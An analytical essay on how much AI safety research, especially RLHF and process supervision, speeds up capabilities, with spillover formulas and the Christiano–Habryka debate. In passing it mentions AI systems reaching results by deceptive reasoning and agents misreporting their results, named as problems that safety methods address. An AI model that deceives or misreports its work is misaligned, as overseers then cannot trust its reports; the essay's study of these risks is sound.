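A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero and would measure nothing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data to compare the benchmarks that had low correlations with capability. The three jailbreak benchmarks clearly agreed with each other, which is evidence that they measure something real. Many of the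 others had very low correlations with one another. They may measure separate aspects of safety, or some of them may be mostly noise. To find out which, an assessor would have to look at the questions or check whether the scores predict how models behave elsewhere.

Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 on a safety test, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the most capable model scores only 0.4 points higher than the least capable. If a method raised the score by ten points, the gain would almost certainly come from something other than greater capability. An assessor should therefore look at how much scores rise with capability as well as how consistently they rise.

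Most importantly, a project can advance capabilities even if its benchmark has a low or negative correlation with them. A team might reduce sycophancy with a new training method that also makes training cheaper. You could not tell this from the correlation of −66.8%, because it describes how existing models score and not what the new method does. Some projects also have no benchmark to check. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

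## Estimating how much time a project saves capability developers

People who worry about spillover mostly worry that dangerous systems will arrive earlier. Benchmark scores only measure how capable a model is, so an assessor has to convert spillover into time before weighing this harm against a project's safety benefit. Nobody has a reliable way to do this, and most of the inputs are guesses. A rough calculation still helps, because people can then debate each guess separately.

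### A rough formula

For an ordinary project, the estimate starts from the project's size compared with the whole field:

days saved per year = 365 × share of capability research effort × discount for not aiming at capabilities × share of the result that others would not have produced soon

Suppose five safety researchers work alongside 5,000 capability researchers. Each safety researcher advances capabilities a tenth as much as a capability researcher does, and others would soon have produced half of that progress anyway. With these invented inputs, the team saves capability developers 365 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.018 days, or about 26 minutes, for each year it works.

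The formula follows Christiano's argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expects safety research to cause only a small part of total capability progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up capabilities. He adds that AI research has diminishing returns to extra people, which the formula doesn't include. If 1% more researchers make the field only 0.5% faster, the estimate falls from 26 minutes to 13. The formula is also based on the assumption that all progress comes from research. If half of it came from buying more computing power, the estimate would halve again.

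Christiano also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety with no regard for spillover, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. With one safety researcher for every nine capability researchers, the formula gives 1/9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.6%, which is consistent with his guess. This shows that his figure doesn't need extreme assumptions, but it doesn't confirm the figure, because the discount of 0.1 and the one half are guesses too.

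### Rare large results

Suppose the same team also has a 1% chance each year of finding something that moves the whole field forward by 30 days, and that others would soon have found half of it. The expected saving rises by 0.01 × 30 × 0.5 = 0.15 days, or 3.6 hours. The total is now about four hours, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from a discovery the team will probably never make.

To judge whether 30 days is a lot, an assessor can compare it with the normal pace of progress. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply "effective compute" by about 3 to 4.5 a year. Effective compute is the computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. The actual computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Together that makes roughly 12- to 18-fold growth a year, and the time saved by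 an efficiency gain is:

days saved = 365 × ln(efficiency gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

A method that cuts training compute by 5% gives a gain of 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053, which saves six or seven days if every developer adopts it and nobody else would have found it. To save 30 days, a method would have to cut compute by about a fifth. This version of the formula is better once a result exists, because the assessor can measure the gain instead of guessing it from team size.

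Past innovations contributed very unevenly to gains in efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations and extrapolated the results to larger ones. Two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Most of the other changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, so the 88% figure depends heavily on the extrapolation, but the skew is large enough that the general pattern probably holds.

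Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from different improvements overlap. Based on their separate effects, several changes should have multiplied efficiency by 21.7, but together they multiplied it by only 7.9. A funder who adds up the estimated savings from many projects will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

However, adding the 3.6 hours to the 26 minutes would count breakthroughs twice, because the field's 365 days of progress a year already include them. If all of that progress came in 30-day steps, there would be about 12 steps a year, and a team with a thousandth of the research effort would have about a 1.2% chance a year of making one if it were trying to. The tenfold discount for a team that isn't trying lowers that chance to about 0.12%.

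So anyone who gives this team a 1% chance is claiming that it is at least eight times as likely to find something big as its size and aims suggest. That is plausible for a team studying how networks learn, but less so for one writing a test for sycophancy. An assessor who can't say why a project is unusually likely to produce a large result should drop the extra term and return to the estimate of 26 minutes. Rare large results may account for most of those 26 minutes too, but they raise a project's expected spillover above the ordinary level only if the project is more likely than usual to produce one.

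### Where the tenfold discount comes from

The discount of one tenth comes from the Long-Term Future Fund manager, almost certainly Lawrence Chan, who guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that only touches on it. The manager mentioned working at ARC Evals, which later became METR, and Chan is the only person from there among the managers listed in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023).

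Chan said he wasn't sure of the exact multiplier, and his guess was about "non-foundational" research. His guess is more plausible for a defence against one kind of attack than for a theory of how networks represent concepts, which might be almost as useful to capability researchers as to safety researchers. For foundational work, an assessor should probably use a much smaller discount or none.

Habryka guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications brings powerful AI forward about a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on building it. Chan's factor of ten is for a different comparison, and Habryka said he picked his number more or less at random, so his guess does little to support Chan's.

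One way to test the discount is to apply it in the opposite direction. Suppose 3% of AI research effort goes to safety and 97% to capabilities, and capability research helps safety a tenth as much as safety research does, per unit of effort. Capability research then contributes 9.7 units of safety progress and safety research contributes 3, so about three-quarters of safety progress is a by-product of capability work. Sam Altman might accept that, but many safety researchers would not. If they think capability work rarely helps safety by accident, they need a reason to believe safety work helps capabilities more often. One possible reason is that capability gains are easier to measure, and so perhaps easier to find by accident.

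The historical record can't settle how much safety research speeds up capabilities. The totals from Gundlach and colleagues cover eight kinds of innovation, and none of them seems to have come from safety research. But if 3% of researchers worked on safety and were exactly as good as everyone else at finding efficiency gains, there would still be a 78% chance (0.97⁸) that none of the eight came from safety researchers. The study also leaves out RLHF, because it measures how efficiently models learn to predict text and RLHF comes after that stage of training.

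Without the discount, the team in the example saves developers 4.4 hours a year instead of 26 minutes. If the true figure is one hundredth, the team saves them less than three minutes. These amounts are all too small to affect whether to fund a useful safety project, so the assessor's time is better spent on whether the project could produce an unusually big result.

### Replaceability

AI safety researcher David Krueger wrote *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* during the debate over releasing GPT-2. He thought the best argument for not worrying about spillover was that someone else would probably do the same work anyway, likely within six months. Concern about capabilities had put him off several ambitious projects, and each time he saw somebody else do the work soon afterwards.

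Krueger mostly accepted the argument but didn't fully trust it. As far as he knew, nobody had examined the question systematically, and researchers who want to continue their work have an obvious motive to believe that it makes no difference. He proposed that one to four people spend up to two years studying the question. He also thought MIRI had a reasonable case for secrecy because its work lay outside the mainstream. His own experience is weak evidence about unusual projects, because the ideas he gave up were apparently ones that other machine-learning researchers were close to having.

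The formula treats replaceability as a fraction, but Krueger treats it as a delay, which can change the answer a lot. Suppose a safety team publishes a method that saves capability developers 30 days, and someone else would have found it six months later. The field is 30 days ahead for those six months, then loses the lead unless people have used the time to build on the method. If dangerous systems are five years away, they arrive no sooner. If they were going to arrive in the fifth month, they arrive up to 30 days early. So "someone else would have done it" is a good defence only when dangerous systems are far away.

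The argument also applies to a project's benefits. Habryka complained that people who played down RLHF's harm had also told him their work on it was unlikely to happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do RLHF, and that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem sooner. This is consistent, but he conceded that the early start was less useful than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

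### Two estimates for RLHF

Christiano has applied this reasoning to his own work. In a footnote he added long after publishing *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He called these figures wild guesses.

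The percentages match the days, since 0.2% of four years (1,461 days) is about three days and 0.5% is about seven. But the estimate is high for one person. If 5,000 people had been working on capabilities, an average researcher would account for 0.02%, so even 0.3% is 15 times the average, with no discount for aiming at safety. Christiano agrees that his effect was unusually large. He thinks he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. The estimate also includes his part in training language models. An assessor in 2017 who based a forecast on the number of researchers would have predicted far too small an effect.

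Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, based his estimate on the outcome instead of the effort. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT was one influence on investment among many, including the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions, the surprising success of transformers and the release of GPT-3. He argued that the shares of the variation credited to each cause had to add up to 100%, "not 100000%", and that the total would be too high if every cause got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT.

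Habryka then tried to show that his $10 billion figure fitted within total AI investment. He put that investment at $200–500 billion a year and guessed that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. His $10 billion was therefore 8–20% of the product-driven part, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product yet. Another reader thought the totals were inflated, because four companies spending $50 billion each would have to hire about 55,000 people apiece.

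Much of this was a misunderstanding, because Christiano had a narrower definition of investment in mind. He was happy to accept an increase of 2–5% on Habryka's definition. He also corrected his own objection, because it is the variances of independent causes that add up, not their effect sizes. If the standard deviation of investment is $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move investment by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

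When credit is divided up, counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total. If a company could not have existed without each of its two founders, each founder's counterfactual impact is the company's entire impact, and together they add up to twice that. The same could be true of RLHF and a good base model. An assessor should not expect the counterfactual speed-ups from different projects to sum to the field's actual progress, although the formula's shares of effort do sum to one.

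Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much time ChatGPT's release saved. Christiano thought that 2–5% more investment might save one or two weeks, or less than one if the increase lasted a single year. He was assuming diminishing returns, since a single year's increase would save 1 to 2.6 weeks if progress rose in proportion to money. His overall estimate for releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI, so he multiplied its effect by three to five, which would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten. He reached 8–16 weeks partly by adding a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

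| Input | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | 2–5% more investment from ChatGPT | The same, but this money counts three to five times as much |
| Who caused it | Mostly a free, easy chat interface and people's outdated idea of what models could do | RLHF, for at least half |
| Replaceability | "A huge correction term" | Low, because no independent laboratory had built the same thing |
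| Rare large effects | Not in his estimate | A small chance of a very large effect on the race |
| Time saved by ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

If RLHF caused half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figure implies that RLHF saved capability developers at least four to eight weeks, whereas Christiano estimates that his own work saved them a few days. Replaceability explains much of this gap. Besides his point about ordinary training on good dialogues, Christiano thought that by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, the public would have noticed anyway what language models could do.

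In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved erratically enough to cause a scandal. This provided a weak test of how replaceable RLHF was. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka took Sydney's behavior as evidence that the next best method produced an unsellable product. Another commenter blamed careless training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka's reading suggests that RLHF was hard to replace only if the observer's guess is right and Microsoft used the alternative competently.

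### Comparing lost time with safety gained

An estimate in hours doesn't show whether a project is worth doing. Ryan Carey proposed a simple model for that decision. Each researcher contributes an amount sᵢ to safety and cᵢ to capabilities. The totals across everyone are s and c, and AI turns out well if s is greater than c/k, where k is an unknown constant. If k is 10, the world needs more than one unit of safety research for every ten units of capability research.

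A new project changes the safety margin, s − c/k, by sᵢ − cᵢ/k. The change is positive when:

sᵢ ÷ cᵢ > 1 ÷ k

If k is 10, a project can advance capabilities and still help, as long as it contributes more than 0.1 units of safety for each unit of capability.

Carey drew a slightly different conclusion, that a project helps if its ratio of safety to capabilities is better than the average for the rest of the world. If 3% of AI research goes to safety, that average is 3 ÷ 97, or about 0.03. A project that is half safety and half capabilities has a ratio of 1, so it passes easily. A commenter objected that if the average project does a lot of harm, a project that does only a little harm still isn't good.

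The two rules rest on different assumptions about when the race ends. Take a project that adds 0.05 units of safety and one unit of capability, with k at 10. If everyone works until a fixed date, the project does harm, because it adds 0.05 units of safety but raises the amount needed by 0.1. If the race instead ends when capabilities reach a dangerous level, the project's unit of capability replaces one that others would have produced. While producing it, they would also have produced about 0.03 units of safety. The project adds more safety than is lost, so it helps. Measuring spillover in time saved fits this second case, where the harm is the safety research that no longer gets done.

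If there are 150 safety researchers in the world and the five-person team's project leaves each of them four hours less to work, the total loss is about 25 days of one person's work, even with the generous 1% chance of a breakthrough. The team contributes five years of work, so its safety research could be worth far less than average and still make up for the loss. The margin would be smaller if extra time also helps in other ways, such as by giving governments longer to prepare.

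Another, more pessimistic comment was that 100 capability researchers might cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers found a way to prevent it. If so, k is below 0.01, and in the fixed-date version of the model a project would need to produce more than 100 units of safety per unit of capability. Even with its safety work counted at full value, the five-person team produces only about two, or 20 if the chance of a breakthrough is excluded.

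People also disagree about which days are lost. One of Carey's readers suggested that if the world turns sharply towards safety shortly before the danger arrives, an assessor should compare a project with that later, more safety-minded world. A day lost in that period would mean much more lost safety research than a day lost now. Christiano took nearly the opposite view of RLHF. He thought that bringing the ChatGPT awakening forward by a week did little harm, because people did so little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. His argument holds if safety research grows in response to what models can do, because the later, busier weeks still happen, only earlier. If the research depends instead on how long it takes to train people and test ideas, the lost week is one of the busier ones at the end.

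Carey concluded that typical safety researchers worry somewhat too much about spillover and too little about how much they contribute to safety. He made exceptions for people drawn to dangerous schemes outside current methods, such as self-improving systems, and for research on AI timelines, which might show others what drives AI progress. A 1% chance of a large effect is also most plausible in these cases.

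### When AI systems do the research

By autumn 2026, the number of researchers had become a poor measure of research effort. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models.

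If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI assistance accounts for 0.8 ÷ 2, or about 40%, of Anthropic's current progress. With a speed-up of 1.4 instead, the share is about 23%. Anyone using a formula based on headcount would attribute this share to people.

This makes some safety projects look riskier than their size suggests. Suppose a small team finds a way to stop AI agents from misreporting their results, making the agents 1% more useful for research. If every developer is like Anthropic and adopts the method, and others would soon have found half of it, the saving is 365 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.73 days a year, or about 18 hours. The five-person team in the first example saved 26 minutes. The difference comes from who uses the result, which can't be inferred from the size of the team.

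Computing power is the obvious replacement for headcount. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate it and how much of their research is done by AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They would treat activities that need little compute as negligible and, when in doubt, count an activity as capability work. Ignoring low-compute activities is sensible for a legal limit, but it would give an influential theoretical paper a spillover of almost zero. Westover and Sheffield say their definition isn't meant to show whether a given activity actually improves capabilities.

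A developer could also measure a project's effect by checking whether it lowers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it would miss any spillover from RLHF. Small training runs can also understate an idea's value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains grew with compute, so a large laboratory might save far more time with a safety team's idea than the team's own tests suggest.

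Anthropic thinks information alone can also speed up other developers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's project was a risk assessment and improved no model, so the formula's discount would have made its spillover look very small. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the information from competitors, so the cuts aren't reliable evidence of how much time the details would have saved.

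Faster progress also changes how much a lead matters. If the whole field moves twice as fast, a 5% compute saving that was worth six or seven days in 2025 is worth about half that, and a competitor who once needed six months to find it may need only three. But dangerous systems may also be closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems on their own, less than a year away. If so, even a three-month lead covers a large part of the remaining time, and replaceability is a weak justification for spillover. Someone who expects another ten years can still rely on replaceability for most mainstream work.

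## Human feedback and scalable oversight: what was later adopted for performance

Most estimates of RLHF's effect rest on people's memories and guesses about what would have happened without it. Published papers give firmer evidence on a narrower point: whether anyone went on to use a safety idea to make models perform better. An assessor can sort that evidence into four steps, roughly from weakest to strongest:

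1. People working on capabilities cite the safety work as an inspiration.
2. An experiment shows that performance improves when researchers add the method, or gets worse when they remove it.
3. The developer of a leading model uses the method in it.
4. Nobody else was likely to have come up with the method as soon.

A method can skip a step, as when developers use it in a leading model without testing what it contributes. Many methods work in an experiment and go no further. The first three steps show only that people adopted an idea. To conclude that the idea made a capability arrive sooner, an assessor also needs evidence of the fourth, which depends on replaceability. Using a safety method to make a model safer doesn't count on this scale, because that is the method's purpose.

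### From video games to InstructGPT

RLHF began as a way to teach goals that nobody can write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table, where a programmer's formula for "clean" would often reward the wrong behaviour. The paper connects this problem to worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. It also predicts that a solution would widen the uses of reinforcement learning in general, so the capability benefit was foreseen from the start.

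Their system showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and the person picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. A clip whose total is one unit higher, for example, has a 73% chance of being chosen. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a new behavior, such as a backflip.

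Little of this was original. The formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed "the same basic approach" as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

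Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away, but a prototype in 2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team that Geoffrey Irving started at OpenAI finished a first version in 2019, after building much of the software it needed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. In a comparison between larger models, length explained about a third of the gap.

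That is evidence at the second step, though only for summaries. The method also drew on a lot of ordinary research. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward of this form:

reward = score from the reward model − β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

The second term penalises the new model for drifting far from the original, where it might produce odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues took this penalty from earlier work on dialogue, and took their method of learning from comparisons from research on ranking, which search engines had also used. Other researchers had already used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing.

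The next project turned the method into a product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which often continued a user's request with more text of the same kind instead of carrying it out. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the models' answers, and the researchers used the rankings for RLHF. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

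Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The reinforcement learning stage for the larger InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger.

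On standard tests, RLHF mostly made the model worse. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, without examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised training only | RLHF | RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
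| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Whether a passage implies a statement (RTE) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

Plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's reading comprehension score by about a third. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the losses by also training on some of GPT-3's original training text during RLHF, and they used this version as InstructGPT. On the DROP benchmark, though, most of the loss came from the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning began, and the added text barely helped.

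Raters in the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison judged how well the models handled requests from OpenAI's customers, nearly half of which were for open-ended writing. A model that tries to do what the user asked has a big advantage on such requests, even if it knows far less, so the result doesn't mean that RLHF made a small model as capable as a huge one. But customers paid for this kind of performance, and OpenAI was already serving them InstructGPT models. RLHF had therefore reached the third step by early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

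### Would supervised training have done nearly as well?

Christiano's case that RLHF was replaceable depends on his claim that "imitation learning works nearly as well." He had seen comparisons between two of OpenAI's later models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and he described the differences as real but modest.

Judged by raters' preferences, it is too strong to say that training a model only to imitate contractors' answers works "nearly as well" as also training it on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only model 73.4% of the time, where two equally good models would each have been preferred half the time. Raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so even a much better model would have lost some comparisons. Contractors who had produced none of the training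 data had similar preferences. The famous comparison with GPT-3 can't settle the question, because GPT-3 had neither kind of training.

Christiano could still be right, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods at equal cost. The supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts and the reward model from 33,000, and OpenAI could have spent the money for the rankings on more written examples. The summarisation result has a similar weakness. The supervised models imitated Reddit users, whose summaries weren't very good, so a model that imitated professional editors might have closed some of the gap.

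*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides newer evidence, describing in unusual detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the leading models of early 2025. Before the last stage of reinforcement learning, the model had already been trained extensively on mathematics and code. The last stage combined more of that training with rewards for answers that a reward model scored highly. The share of comparisons the model won on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges the answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

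DeepSeek changed several things at once, so this isn't a clean experiment. It also created the preference data with ArenaHard's prompt format, which means the model was trained for a judge much like the one in the test. But the pattern matches InstructGPT's, where training on preferences makes answers more appealing and does much less for mathematics. Christiano can cite this as evidence that RLHF adds little of the capability that makes AI dangerous, but critics who worry about investment can also cite it, because more appealing answers make AI products easier to sell.

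The fourth step is harder to judge. The method's ingredients were mostly old, and several groups were training language models on human feedback before InstructGPT. But most researchers had dismissed the approach in 2017, and OpenAI's safety-minded teams took about five years to get from Atari games to a product. Someone else would very likely have combined the ingredients eventually, but it isn't clear that they would have done so by 2022. RLHF clearly meets the third step, and the case that it meets the fourth is reasonable but disputed.

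### What developers built on RLHF

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers soon tried using ratings from AI instead. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. People write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to criticise and compare answers. The method came directly out of safety work. Its aims included learning how AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, stopping models from dodging difficult questions, and saving the time developers spent collecting new ratings whenever they changed what they wanted. Saving that time is just as useful to someone who wants a more capable model.

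DeepSeek used AI ratings to make R1 more helpful. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek averaged the judgments, discarded pairs whose scores were too close, and trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000. AI feedback is therefore on the third step. It is less clear how much safety research contributed, because DeepSeek took the judge's prompt from ArenaHard, a capability benchmark. People who build benchmarks also needed a cheap substitute for human raters, and could well have developed AI feedback on their own. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, but largely to shape its conduct, the method's original purpose.

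*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, simplified RLHF in a different way, by removing both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model. For any given reward, the best such model satisfies:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

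Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for one question add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ reference probability) + β × ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting the remaining terms into the 2017 formula gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B, using only the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers. Suppose β is 0.1, and the new model is twice as likely as the reference model to give A and half as likely to give B. The difference in reward is 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, which gives a 53% chance that the person prefers A. If people did prefer A, training adjusts the model to raise that probability.

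In its creators' experiments, DPO did as well as existing RLHF methods or better with hardly any tuning, which puts it at least on the second step. Its objective came entirely from RLHF, and the algebra was new. DPO also showed that developers could do without RLHF's reinforcement learning, but they still needed the comparisons between answers, so the human preferences were harder to replace.

DeepSeek went the other way with R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1. It kept the reinforcement learning and dropped the preferences. For mathematics, a program checked whether the final answer was right, and for code, a compiler ran the model's program on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format. For each question, it produced 16 answers, and DeepSeek scored each one relative to the group:

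advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

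This gain in reasoning is much larger than any in the InstructGPT table, so it matters how much of it an assessor attributes to RLHF. DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of the one that Stiennon and Ouyang used, but it needs less compute. It has a similar penalty for drifting from a reference model. However, the earlier algorithm and the penalty both came from outside the safety work, as did the idea of rewarding a language model with an automatic score, which researchers had long used to train translation and summarisation systems. R1-Zero also succeeded on tasks where the reward can be written down, which are not the tasks that Christiano and colleagues had set out to handle.

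Later developers may have gained from RLHF the experience of running reinforcement learning on large language models, including confidence that it was worth doing. DeepSeek cites InstructGPT as a standard example of this kind of training. That is evidence at the first step, and a fair assessor would stop there. If the experience was decisive, RLHF's spillover goes far beyond ChatGPT, but showing this would take more than citations.

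### Process supervision

Outcome supervision rewards a model only for its final answer, so the model can be rewarded for bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Some safety researchers worry that a more powerful system trained this way could get good results by deceptive or unethical means. Process supervision, a form of scalable oversight, instead gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

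Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two at DeepMind, using a 70-billion-parameter model and primary-school word problems. Each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem. It then chose between them by majority vote or with a reward model, which had learned either from final answers or from people's judgments of individual steps. Human raters also looked for bad steps in solutions that reached the right answer:

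| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answer | Bad step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

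Supervising the steps made little difference to how often the final answer was right, but it greatly reduced bad reasoning. The figures for bad steps are noisy because they rest on 200 problems per system and raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Still, a clear improvement in oversight with hardly any gain in performance is almost exactly what a cautious funder hopes for. A before-and-after test in late 2022 would have found almost no sign that process supervision speeds up capabilities.

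Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI and got a different result. It used a model based on GPT-4 and harder problems, from the MATH dataset. It also trained on about 800,000 labels for individual steps, covering 75,000 solutions, compared with about 10,000 labels in Uesato and colleagues' study. Labelers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current reward model scored highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

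The process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.99 at every step scores about 0.90, but if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.27. The process model is trained on labels that identify the first mistake in a failed solution, whereas an outcome reward model has to infer where the solution went wrong.

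The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when the process reward model chose from a large pool of solutions, clearly more than with an outcome reward model or majority voting. On recent science and mathematics exams, which the model could not have seen in training, it scored 72.9% with the process model, 63.8% with the outcome model and 61.3% with voting. The comparison was unfair because the large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small ones on identical sets. Process supervision again did better at every dataset size they tried.

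"Let's Verify Step by Step" called the capability gain from process supervision a "negative alignment tax". The researchers deliberately advertised the gain, hoping it would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, on the theory that developers are more likely to use a safety method if it also improves performance. They also published all their labels.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to judge finished solutions, and deliberately didn't use it to train the model that wrote them. Uesato and colleagues had tried that kind of training and found no advantage. The final answer was wrong 12.9% of the time after training with a process reward model and 12.7% of the time with an outcome reward model. Process supervision had therefore reached the second step only as a way to pick answers, not to train a better model.

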